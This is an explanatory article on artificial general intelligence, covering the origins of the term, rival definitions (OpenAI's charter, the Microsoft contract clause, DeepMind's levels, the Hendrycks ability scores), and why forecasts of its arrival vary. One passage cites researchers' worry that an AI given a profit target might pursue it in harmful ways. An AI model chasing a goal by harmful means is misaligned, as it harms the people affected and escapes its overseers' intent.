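# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, whether memory and speed may be assumed unlimited, and why forecasts of its arrival are so uncertain

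## What the term means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Such a system could draft a contract, plan an experiment and learn an unfamiliar board game, whereas most earlier AI programs did only one job of that kind. Beyond this, researchers disagree about which tasks count, how well the machine must do them, whether it must learn them for itself, and how much time and memory it may use. In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both declared that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

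### From Dartmouth to a name

The aim of building machines with general intelligence is as old as the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They asked for ten men and two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, and expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in that time. Their plan did not confine a machine to a single task. Minsky was still as ambitious in 1970, when he predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

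By the late 1990s, much of the field had turned to narrower goals. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, exemplified the period. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal and adopted the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to return to it.

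The phrase is slightly older than that movement. Its earliest known use is in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, which may be why AI researchers missed it for years. His definition covered systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that the systems need not be conscious.

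The second origin is better known. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* that the term lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he got, and that he learned of Gubrud's paper only later.

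Peter Voss, another researcher in the same circle, gives a different account, relayed in *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), in which he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. Goertzel has sometimes left open whether Legg or Voss suggested it, so the credit to Legg is likely but not certain. Goertzel remembers the book's date as 2005, while Voss and the usual citation give 2007. By 2007 the name was already in use. Goertzel and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a yearly conference followed from 2008.

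In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) reserved the term for work "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". They acknowledged that their definition, which TRT World quotes, was loose. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

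Gubrud's definition was about whether a machine could take a person's place at work, and it included the speed of the hardware, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin focused on what the machine could learn and set no figure for speed or memory. A machine could therefore meet one definition and fail the other. For example, a system built to do every existing job but unable to learn anything new could do the industrial and military work Gubrud described, at least until the jobs changed, but it would not meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition.

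The name also had critics from the start. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative". It divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their effort on limited goals. Yet some of those goals, such as game-playing, later helped advance the whole field.

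Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, but many current definitions of AGI would not require this. Robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs long after computers had mastered hard mathematics, and Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks as a result. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

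### Terms that people confuse with AGI

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now use the term to mean a superhuman machine or a conscious one. The older vocabulary has separate terms for these ideas.

A *narrow AI* is competent only at the kind of task its makers built or trained it to do. The classic example is Deep Blue, which could only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives a more recent one, AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than any human scientist. A narrow system can be this capable because how well a system performs and how widely it performs are separate scales. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which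 were general but barely articulate.

McCarthy and others of the older generation called the goal *human-level AI*. This phrase specifies the level of performance, while "AGI" emphasizes breadth. An example would be a machine that could replace an ordinary office clerk and do the whole job about as well, but no better. The two phrases overlap heavily, and many writers use them interchangeably. A machine would probably never perform at exactly the human level. Gubrud pointed out that a machine with merely human abilities would work without tiring, that its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling for each copy, and that electronic components already passed signals about a million times faster than neurons.

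In philosophy, *strong AI* is the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. This is Goertzel's paraphrase of John Searle, the philosopher who named the view in order to attack it. If a program comforted a widower as skilfully as an old friend would, a believer in strong AI would hold that it understands his grief, whereas someone who calls it a step towards AGI need only hold that it comforts him well. The two terms came to be confused partly because the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the phrase for that reason, and also because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built systems like Deep Blue.

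*Superintelligence* goes beyond all of these. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard early description in 1964, of a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk, 2026). Good observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. A system that beat every living mathematician, novelist and general at their own work would be an example, while one that did the work of an average mathematician, novelist and staff officer might qualify as AGI but would fall far short of Good's description.

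### Turing machines, language models and the context window

Some definitions of AGI come from mathematics and describe an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each square is blank or holds one symbol. At each step the head reads its square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which of a fixed number of internal states the machine enters next.

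A Turing machine needs very few rules to add one to a binary number. Its head starts at the right-hand end of the number. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. So 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). With the right table of rules, a Turing machine can work out anything that a modern computer can, only far more slowly. Unlike any real computer, it has a tape that never runs out and no limit on how long it may run.

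A problem is *computable* if some fixed procedure of this kind gives the right answer in every case after a finite number of steps. The best-known problem that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. To see why no program can always decide this correctly, suppose that one did, and call it H. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of H's answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". H would be wrong about that program either way, so H cannot exist.

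Computability is a very generous standard, however. Perfect chess is computable because, under rules that force every game to end, there are only finitely many possible games, and a procedure could in principle work back through all of them. No physical machine could finish doing so. If AGI is defined only by what a system could *eventually* do, this procedure counts as a perfect chess player, and a good part of the argument over definitions is about whether that is acceptable.

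Most systems now presented as AGI, or close to it, are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. A language model takes the text so far, calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is a narrow task to train on, but Agüera y Arcas argues that it is a special one because good predictions require both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.

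The *context window* is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The user's question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the answer in progress all have to fit inside it. A window of 100,000 tokens holds roughly 75,000 English words, about the length of a novel. Once a conversation outgrows the window, some earlier text drops out and no longer influences the next word unless the surrounding software puts it, or a summary of it, back in.

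The model also has a second store, the internal settings left by training. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes this store as frozen once training ends. If a user tells a model on Monday that the office has moved, the model will still have the old address in a new conversation on Tuesday unless something supplies the new one again. A machine with Turing's unlimited tape could keep the new address.

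### What a forecast of a year contains

When somebody predicts AGI "by 2040", the single year usually stands in for a whole spread of beliefs. A forecaster who is unsure can express the spread as a forecast distribution, which gives, for every year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of it. Here is an invented forecaster:

| By the end of | Probability that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
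| 2030 | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2100 | 90% |

She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 (her 10% year, or 10th percentile), a 50% chance by 2040 (her median), and a 90% chance by 2100 (her 90% year). The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

If a newspaper prints only her median year, 2040, readers cannot tell her forecast from that of a second forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2037, 2040 and 2044, because a median does not show how wide a distribution is. Yet the two forecasts differ in ways that matter for decisions. She gives AGI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2030, which is enough to worry a government with no rules in place, while he thinks so early a date very unlikely. She also gives it a one in four chance of arriving after 2060 or not at all, while he thinks it very unlikely to take that long.

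A forecaster's median can also move a long way without her changing her mind. Suppose 2040 ends without AGI and our first forecaster has learned nothing else. Half of her probability was on dates that have now passed, so she has to discard it and scale up the rest. Her new median is the date by which she originally gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving, which is 2060. Someone comparing the two medians would see a shift of twenty years, though she only applied her original beliefs consistently.

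The possibility that AGI never arrives makes median forecasts harder to compare, because some forecasters state a median only for the cases in which it does arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI never arrives. Over all cases, his median is the year by which he thinks the probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50%. If he counts only the cases in which it arrives, his median is the year by which that probability reaches 30% (half of the remaining 60%), which could be decades earlier.

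People who publicly predict when AGI will arrive seldom say how likely they think their dates are. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, thought early in 2026 that AGI was three to five years away, and by October he expected it within two to three, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He attached no probability to either range, so we don't know how sure he was. If AGI took four years from October, his forecast might have been badly wrong, or he might have given a 40% chance to it taking that long.

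Hassabis specifies that his forecast is for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Other people forecast different things, and surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which has its own definition. Two forecasters can therefore give different years even if they agree about how the technology will develop, or expect quite different machines in the same year. Why the date of AGI is so uncertain thus depends partly on what counts as AGI.

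## Definitions based on the work a system can do

One family of definitions depends only on what a system can do, not on whether it thinks as people do or is conscious. Turing took this approach in his imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether the partner is a person or a machine. But people are easy to fool in conversation, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rejected the game as a test of AGI because language models already passed some versions of it. Other definitions are based on whether the machine can do useful work.

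### Jobs, coffee and OpenAI's charter

In 2005, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The coffee test, from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house, find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and make a cup of coffee. Almost any adult can do this. But a robot that passed might be unable to do anything else, and a system that could run an accounts department would fail because it has no body.

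OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of this kind, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition must first settle several questions.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. In an economy of 100 workers, 70 might earn $30,000 a year and 30 might earn $120,000. A system that outperformed only the 30 high earners would cover 63% of the work measured by wages, but 30% measured by the number of jobs.

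Definitions limited to "economically valuable" work leave out anything that has no price, such as raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues object that intelligence includes abilities whose economic value is unclear, like artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They grant that economic measures capture some of this value indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotional intelligence may help a chief executive.

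Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable too, so OpenAI's definition, read literally, might require AGI to have very good robots. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean this, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since the division was still open when OpenAI wrote the charter.

The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. Beating the average accountant is much easier than beating the best one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one definition that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, and another, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that requires only resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Reliability differs from average quality, since a system might draft better contracts than most lawyers and still invent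 a clause in one contract in a hundred.

The charter sets no limit on cost. A system that used $10,000 of electricity to draft a letter could outperform every secretary and still be too expensive to replace any of them. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to be both better and cheaper than human workers.

"Highly autonomous" does not specify how much supervision a system may need. It might cover a system that works alone for an hour between checks, or only one that works alone for a year. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* omits this condition and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could describe a system that only answers questions.

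### The definition in a contract

These gaps did little harm while the definition only described an aim. But the definition also went into OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

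The 36-page contract of 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI was almost word for word the charter's, according to an item from The Verge in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a criterion that was easier to check. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the report as saying that OpenAI's systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate about $100 billion for early investors. The passage that Willison quotes from The Information requires only the ability to generate those profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first. Either way, the target looked distant, because OpenAI was losing money and did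 not expect an annual profit before 2029.

Profit is easier to measure than "most work", but it has little to do with generality. A narrow system that excelled at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a fully general one might never do so if competitors sold equally good systems at cost. A test by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the same weakness on a smaller scale. He would give an AI $100,000 and ask it to turn this into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like that the task is complex and has many steps, but they consider it narrower than the charter's definition and worry that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

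Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not include the panel members' names or a definition for them to apply. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue and lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models built after AGI, would last through 2032 regardless.

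In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, remained the same. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a revised deal under which its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

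Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirmed this and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. The April terms still applied in late October 2026, when Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that Microsoft had received $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in one quarter. That sum includes cloud services as well as the revenue share.

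So after seven years the companies dropped the definition rather than repair it. OpenAI's general principles, which Altman rewrote that month, also put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI reportedly depends on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

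### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Shane Legg, rate a system on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

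| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Pocket calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
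| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Japanese is compared with people who know Japanese, and must do at least as well as the median one. "Competent" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds. A Competent AGI would have to come close to matching the median lawyer, the median programmer and the median translator of every major language, and no living person is as good as all of them.

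*Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. A system's overall level depends on how it performs across most tasks, so the paper classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that systems from about 2024 were still at that level.

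The ratings describe what a system can do, whether or not anybody is using it that way. Morris and colleagues want to keep legal and social obstacles out of the definition, and they criticise the charter for seeming to require that a system already be at work in the economy. A system can perform much worse in practice than its rating suggests. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as an Expert narrow system because it drew better than most people, but in practice it might only be Competent, since few users could write the instructions that produced its best images.

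A separate scale for autonomy describes how people and the system divide the work. At Level 0, people do everything themselves. At Level 1 the AI is a tool, like an app that translates a street sign, and at Level 2 it is a consultant, which might summarise documents on request. At Level 3 it collaborates with a person on equal terms. At Level 4 the AI leads the work and people guide it, and at Level 5 it works as an agent on its own. The authors expected Level 5 to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but a system's owners may decide against it. A hospital could own an Expert AGI and allow it to act only as a consultant. The system would still rank as an Expert AGI in the grid, though it would hardly be "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense.

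Morris and colleagues think the charter's definition corresponds best to Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile, and most other definitions to Competent AGI. But the charter's wording also allows a lower threshold, because a system that beat three quarters of accountants would outperform humans in an ordinary sense and still be only Competent.

The grid defines performance much more precisely than generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five degrees of it instead. The performance percentiles are also hard to use at present. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels, finds that existing efforts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without such comparisons, nobody can say with much confidence whether a system is at the 50th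 percentile or the 90th on most tasks.

### A system that does 95% of every office job

The definitions differ in several ways at once:

| | Employment test | OpenAI's charter | Competent AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Paid jobs | Economically valuable work | Cognitive tasks, paid or not |
| How many | A fraction, up to all | Most | Most |
| How well | Acceptably | Better than humans | As well as the median skilled adult |
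| Cost | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Supervision | Unspecified | Very little | Rated separately |
| Physical work | Included | Not excluded | Not required |
| Learning new tasks | Unspecified | Unspecified | Required |

A system might do 95% of the tasks in every office job better than a typical employee but be unable to do the other 5%.

If Nilsson's test counts only whole jobs, this system scores zero on office work, because every job includes something it cannot do. But one person could in principle do the missing 5% of twenty jobs, so nineteen of every twenty office workers might lose their jobs even though the system cannot do any whole job. Counting tasks instead would give a score of 95%, which is a better warning of those losses.

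By the charter's standard, the system clearly does most office work. If physical work also counts, the system does at least half of the total only if office work makes up at least 53% of all economically valuable work. Whether it is highly autonomous depends on which 5% of office work it can't do. If an insurance claim takes twenty steps and the system always fails at one of them, a person has to step in on every claim. But if the missing 5% is a half-day meeting once a fortnight, the system can work alone the rest of the time.

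It is harder to say whether the system is a Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues give more than one rule. They define the levels by performance on "most" cognitive tasks, so 95% of office tasks might well be enough if office work is typical of mental work. But when they discuss testing, they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, probably below 100%, and decline to name it. They also write that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The 5% of office tasks the system cannot do would usually be tasks of this sort.

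The contents of the 5% therefore matter more than the figure. A system that cannot carry boxes to the storeroom can still be a Competent AGI, since the grid doesn't require physical tasks. But a system that can't learn a new procedure, or can't tell when it needs to ask for help, does not qualify, because the paper treats both abilities as prerequisites for generality.

The system could probably earn $100 billion, so it might have met the profit condition in Microsoft's contract. It would fail the coffee test unless it had a body. It also would not meet the definitions of HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), the two terms used in surveys of researchers, because these require machines to be able to do every task or every occupation.

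### A threshold that moves

If such a system went on sale, employers would reorganise jobs around it, and before long the 5% it could not do would make up most of office workers' paid work. The main objection to work-based definitions is therefore that the threshold moves as the economy adapts to AI.

If AGI means a system that can do most economically valuable work, and value is measured by what employers spend, a system can stop being AGI without becoming less capable. Suppose that at release a system can do tasks that account for $60 of every $100 employers spend on work. Competition then cuts the price of those tasks to a tenth, while the other tasks still cost $40 and employers buy the same amount of everything. The tasks the system can do now account for $6 of every $46 spent, or 13%.

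In 1800 most Americans worked in farming, and modern farm machinery far outperforms them at most of that work. Nobody considers this machinery AGI, partly because people now do other work that it cannot do.

One remedy is to fix the list of work at a date, much as statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods. AGI would then mean outperforming humans at, for example, most of the paid work of 2018. But the list would become outdated, and a system could eventually pass by being good at jobs that no longer existed. The levels face the same problem, because Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of AGI definitions and finds that several levels make it harder to shift the goalposts than a single yes-or-no threshold does. But the framework has no fixed procedure for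 revising the levels or the tests, so its developers can change them at their discretion.

Defenders of work-based definitions can reply that the threshold should move, because the aim is to measure what matters to society. A government needs to know whether people can still earn a living. If machines have taken old jobs but people have found new ones, the government faces the familiar problem of helping workers change occupation, but retraining will not help if machines can also take the new jobs as fast as they appear.

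Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, goes further and looks only at the economic result. He has dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking, and according to The Daily Star, his own benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10%. But such growth depends on laws, investment and firms' willingness to change, as well as on what machines can do, so it could come years after a system capable of producing it.

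The reply gives governments a good reason to track a moving threshold, but it is less useful to forecasters. If a forecaster says in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2040, the economy may have changed so much by then that nobody can agree whether she was right. She would do better to name the tasks in advance. Another option is to include learning in the definition, because a system that could learn each new job as it appeared would stay above the threshold however far it moved.

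## Definitions based on mental abilities and on learning

Some researchers define AGI by mental abilities instead of by the work those abilities make possible. Examples are a lasting memory and some skill at unfamiliar problems, both of which a system would need to learn each new job as it appeared. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition of this kind. It requires an AGI to at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

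### Ten abilities

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of mental testing. Psychologists gave people many different tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at folding them too, so both skills belong to a broad ability called visual processing. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow skills at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

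One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out the bodily ones because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They chose ten abilities worth 10 points each, and only a system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the points they awarded to two OpenAI models.

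| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
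| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; identify the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
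| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't set a fixed exam for producing these numbers. A human grader questions the system and judges its answers, using the best tests available at the time, so two graders could reach different totals. If a grader suspects that a developer trained its model on the examples, the grader should reword them or try similar ones.

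Some of the tasks come from clinical tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right or wrong. GPT-5 scored zero on this kind of adaptation, which counts for only one point out of 100.

Speed and the three kinds of memory make up 40 of the 100 points. A system that needed an hour to read a page would lose points here, whereas Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter set no time limit. The standard is human performance, so a system doesn't need perfect memory or instant answers, and it gets no extra credit for them. GPT-5 earned three of the ten points for speed by reading, writing and doing simple arithmetic quickly. It lost the other seven on tasks such as reacting to a stimulus or moving a pointer, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

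Some accounts give GPT-5's total as 58%. Both figures appear in the paper because its summary table lists 5 points for working memory, while the detailed scores add up to 4.

GPT-5 scored lowest on storing new memories, where it got zero. A well-educated adult can remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 had no appreciable ability of this kind. Developers compensate with very long context windows, or with software that searches stored documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and don't scale to tasks that build up weeks of experience, and that looking up a document can't replace learning from events.

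These scores describe systems from 2025 and earlier, so the 57% is a poor guide to how far current systems are from the definition. Nobody seems to have published scores for the models released in 2026. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on the original scores.

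### What an average hides

Adding ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Suppose system A scores 60% on all ten abilities, while system B scores 80% on nine and zero on the tenth. B has the higher mean, 72% to 60%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, reverses the order. A still gets 60%, but B gets zero because multiplying by zero gives zero.

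Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths should not make up for weaknesses so easily, because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs a memory that lasts. Fourati therefore uses a whole family of averages, which differ in a number *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the average is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

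With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For very large negative values of *p*, the result is close to the score for the weakest ability. Fourati's final measure is the average of all the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1.

| | Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric (*p* = 0) | Harmonic (*p* = −1) | Final measure |
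|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero, because one of its scores is zero, but Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives 16%. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. The zero is also inexact, since Hendrycks and colleagues elsewhere describe the memory score as "near 0%". If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39%. Rounding one score down to zero can therefore affect the mean more than years of progress on other abilities.

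The final measure is less erratic but can still give strange results. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score about 38%, slightly below a system that scored 40% on all ten. Yet the first system could match a well-educated adult at nearly any task that did not need the missing ability, while the second would be mediocre at everything.

Fourati offers outside evidence that the stricter measure is better. That measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24% rather than 58%. The 24% is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's score of 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. But this evidence is weak, because there is no reason a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of human ability, and two near matches could easily be a coincidence.

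On the same measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%, but only across 17 ordinary benchmarks that did not test whether a model remembers new things, so this score is not comparable with GPT-5's 24%. Fourati warns against reading any such percentage as a fraction of AGI when the tests leave out an essential ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this point. They write that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also describe equal weighting as one of many reasonable choices. The choice of average or weights doesn't affect what counts as AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability gets 100% from all of these averages.

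The choice of average alone can shift a forecast by seven years. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that pace, a system would reach 100% early in 2029. On Fourati's measure, the gain was 17 points, and the same calculation gives 2036. Two data points are too few to support either date.

### Does a general machine need a human profile?

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but later earned a degree and wrote a dozen books. She would have scored zero for visual and auditory processing and lost most of the points for working memory, because those tests mainly use images and sounds. Her total would have been at most 72%, and her geometric mean would have been zero. She clearly had general intelligence, so a low score on this scale cannot by itself show that a mind lacks it.

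Memory seems harder to replace than sight or hearing. Henry Molaison, an American patient, could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ remained normal, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Keller used touch and language to learn what sighted and hearing people know, but Molaison had no substitute for his missing memory. This suggests that an ability deserves more weight if nothing else can replace it. Equal weights don't account for this, and neither does Fourati's measure, which penalises a zero in any ability equally.

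In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind group makes some allowance for the difference. Their list also has ten entries, but it follows mental processes more closely: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as knowing when it is unsure. The group accepts that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and expects that some features of the human mind will turn out not to matter in machines. But they think a system significantly weaker than people in any of the ten would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

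The group would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each of the ten abilities, rather than a single total. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, tested under the same conditions as the system. The group leaves speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it on every task. This seems sensible, because a score that combined speed with ability would not show a buyer whether a system was slow or made mistakes.

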